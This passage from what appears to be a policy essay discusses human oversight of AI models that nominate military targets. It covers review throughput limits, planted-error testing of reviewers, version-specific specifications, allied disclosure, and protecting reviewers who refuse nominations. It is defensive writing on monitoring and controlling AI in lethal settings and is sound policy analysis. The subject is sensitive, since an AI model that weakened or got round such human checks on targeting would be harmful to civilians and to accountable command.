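Making handlers responsible for the model's mistakes is fair only if they can reject a version they don't trust. As a practical compromise, each country could assign a few experienced reviewers to its model. They would join the tests, write some of the planted errors and teach the other reviewers, including the ally's. The commander would still answer for the decision to use the model.

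### Objections to detailed specifications

Some critics will say that this much detail slows a force down. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" against an enemy who lets machines act alone. It rightly limits this argument to certain decisions in certain environments. For example, the specification for a ship's defensive gun could set aside no time for reviewing each shot and focus on when the operator may switch to automatic mode.

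For target review, the limit means that some real targets would escape. If 300 nominations arrive in a shift and the cell checks 134, the other 166 wait. In the earlier example, about 45 of those would be real targets and about 121 would not. A commander who finds the delay unacceptable can bring in more reviewers. Approving all 166 unchecked instead would mean attacking nearly three wrong objects for every real target.

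Models also change faster than rules. *MIL-STD-882E* dates from 2012, and by October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in it, according to DeLuca and Vega. A replacement was still only a possibility. Forces can limit this problem by putting a specification's figures in an annex, separate from lasting parts such as the right to refuse. The annex would apply to one version of each model and lapse when that version changes.

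Even so, frequent updates would be a problem. A team that works one shift a day needs ten days to complete a ten-shift test, so a supplier who updated the model every week would change it before the test ended. The force would have to keep each version longer or accept a shorter test after small updates, with a much less certain result.

Allies may refuse to disclose how their models work, but the joint cell can function without full disclosure. Dutch reviewers could practise on several hundred of the Danish model's outputs, with the correct answers, without seeing its code or training images. Wood's claim that familiarity matters more than transparency supports this approach, although probably few governments would let foreign operators take part in a model's training. However, the Danes could choose flattering examples, and the Dutch still wouldn't know whether the two models learned from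 similar images. If Denmark refused even to provide practice outputs, the cell could treat the Danish model's nominations as tips about where to look and require other evidence before approving them.

The most serious objection to written duties is that they give an inquiry more ways to blame the operator. Boardman and McNeish call control "nominal" when the operator is there mainly to satisfy a policy or serve as a moral crumple zone. To reduce this risk, a specification should pair each duty with the conditions needed to perform it. For example, the reviewer must check the second source, and the commander must provide that source and the time to read it. If the commander orders the limit lifted and sends 300 nominations, an inquiry should attribute the resulting errors first to that order.

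People earlier in the process need their roles specified too. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle*, from the engineering standards body IEEE, is meant to help determine human responsibility across a military system's life. An integrator's specification could cover links between databases, such as the one missing at Minab, and give the integrator the authority to insist on them.

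None of this helps if reviewers who refuse nominations lose their next promotion. An inspector could check for this by comparing the careers of reviewers who often press "hold" with those of colleagues who rarely do, although with four reviewers on a shift it would take years to see a pattern.
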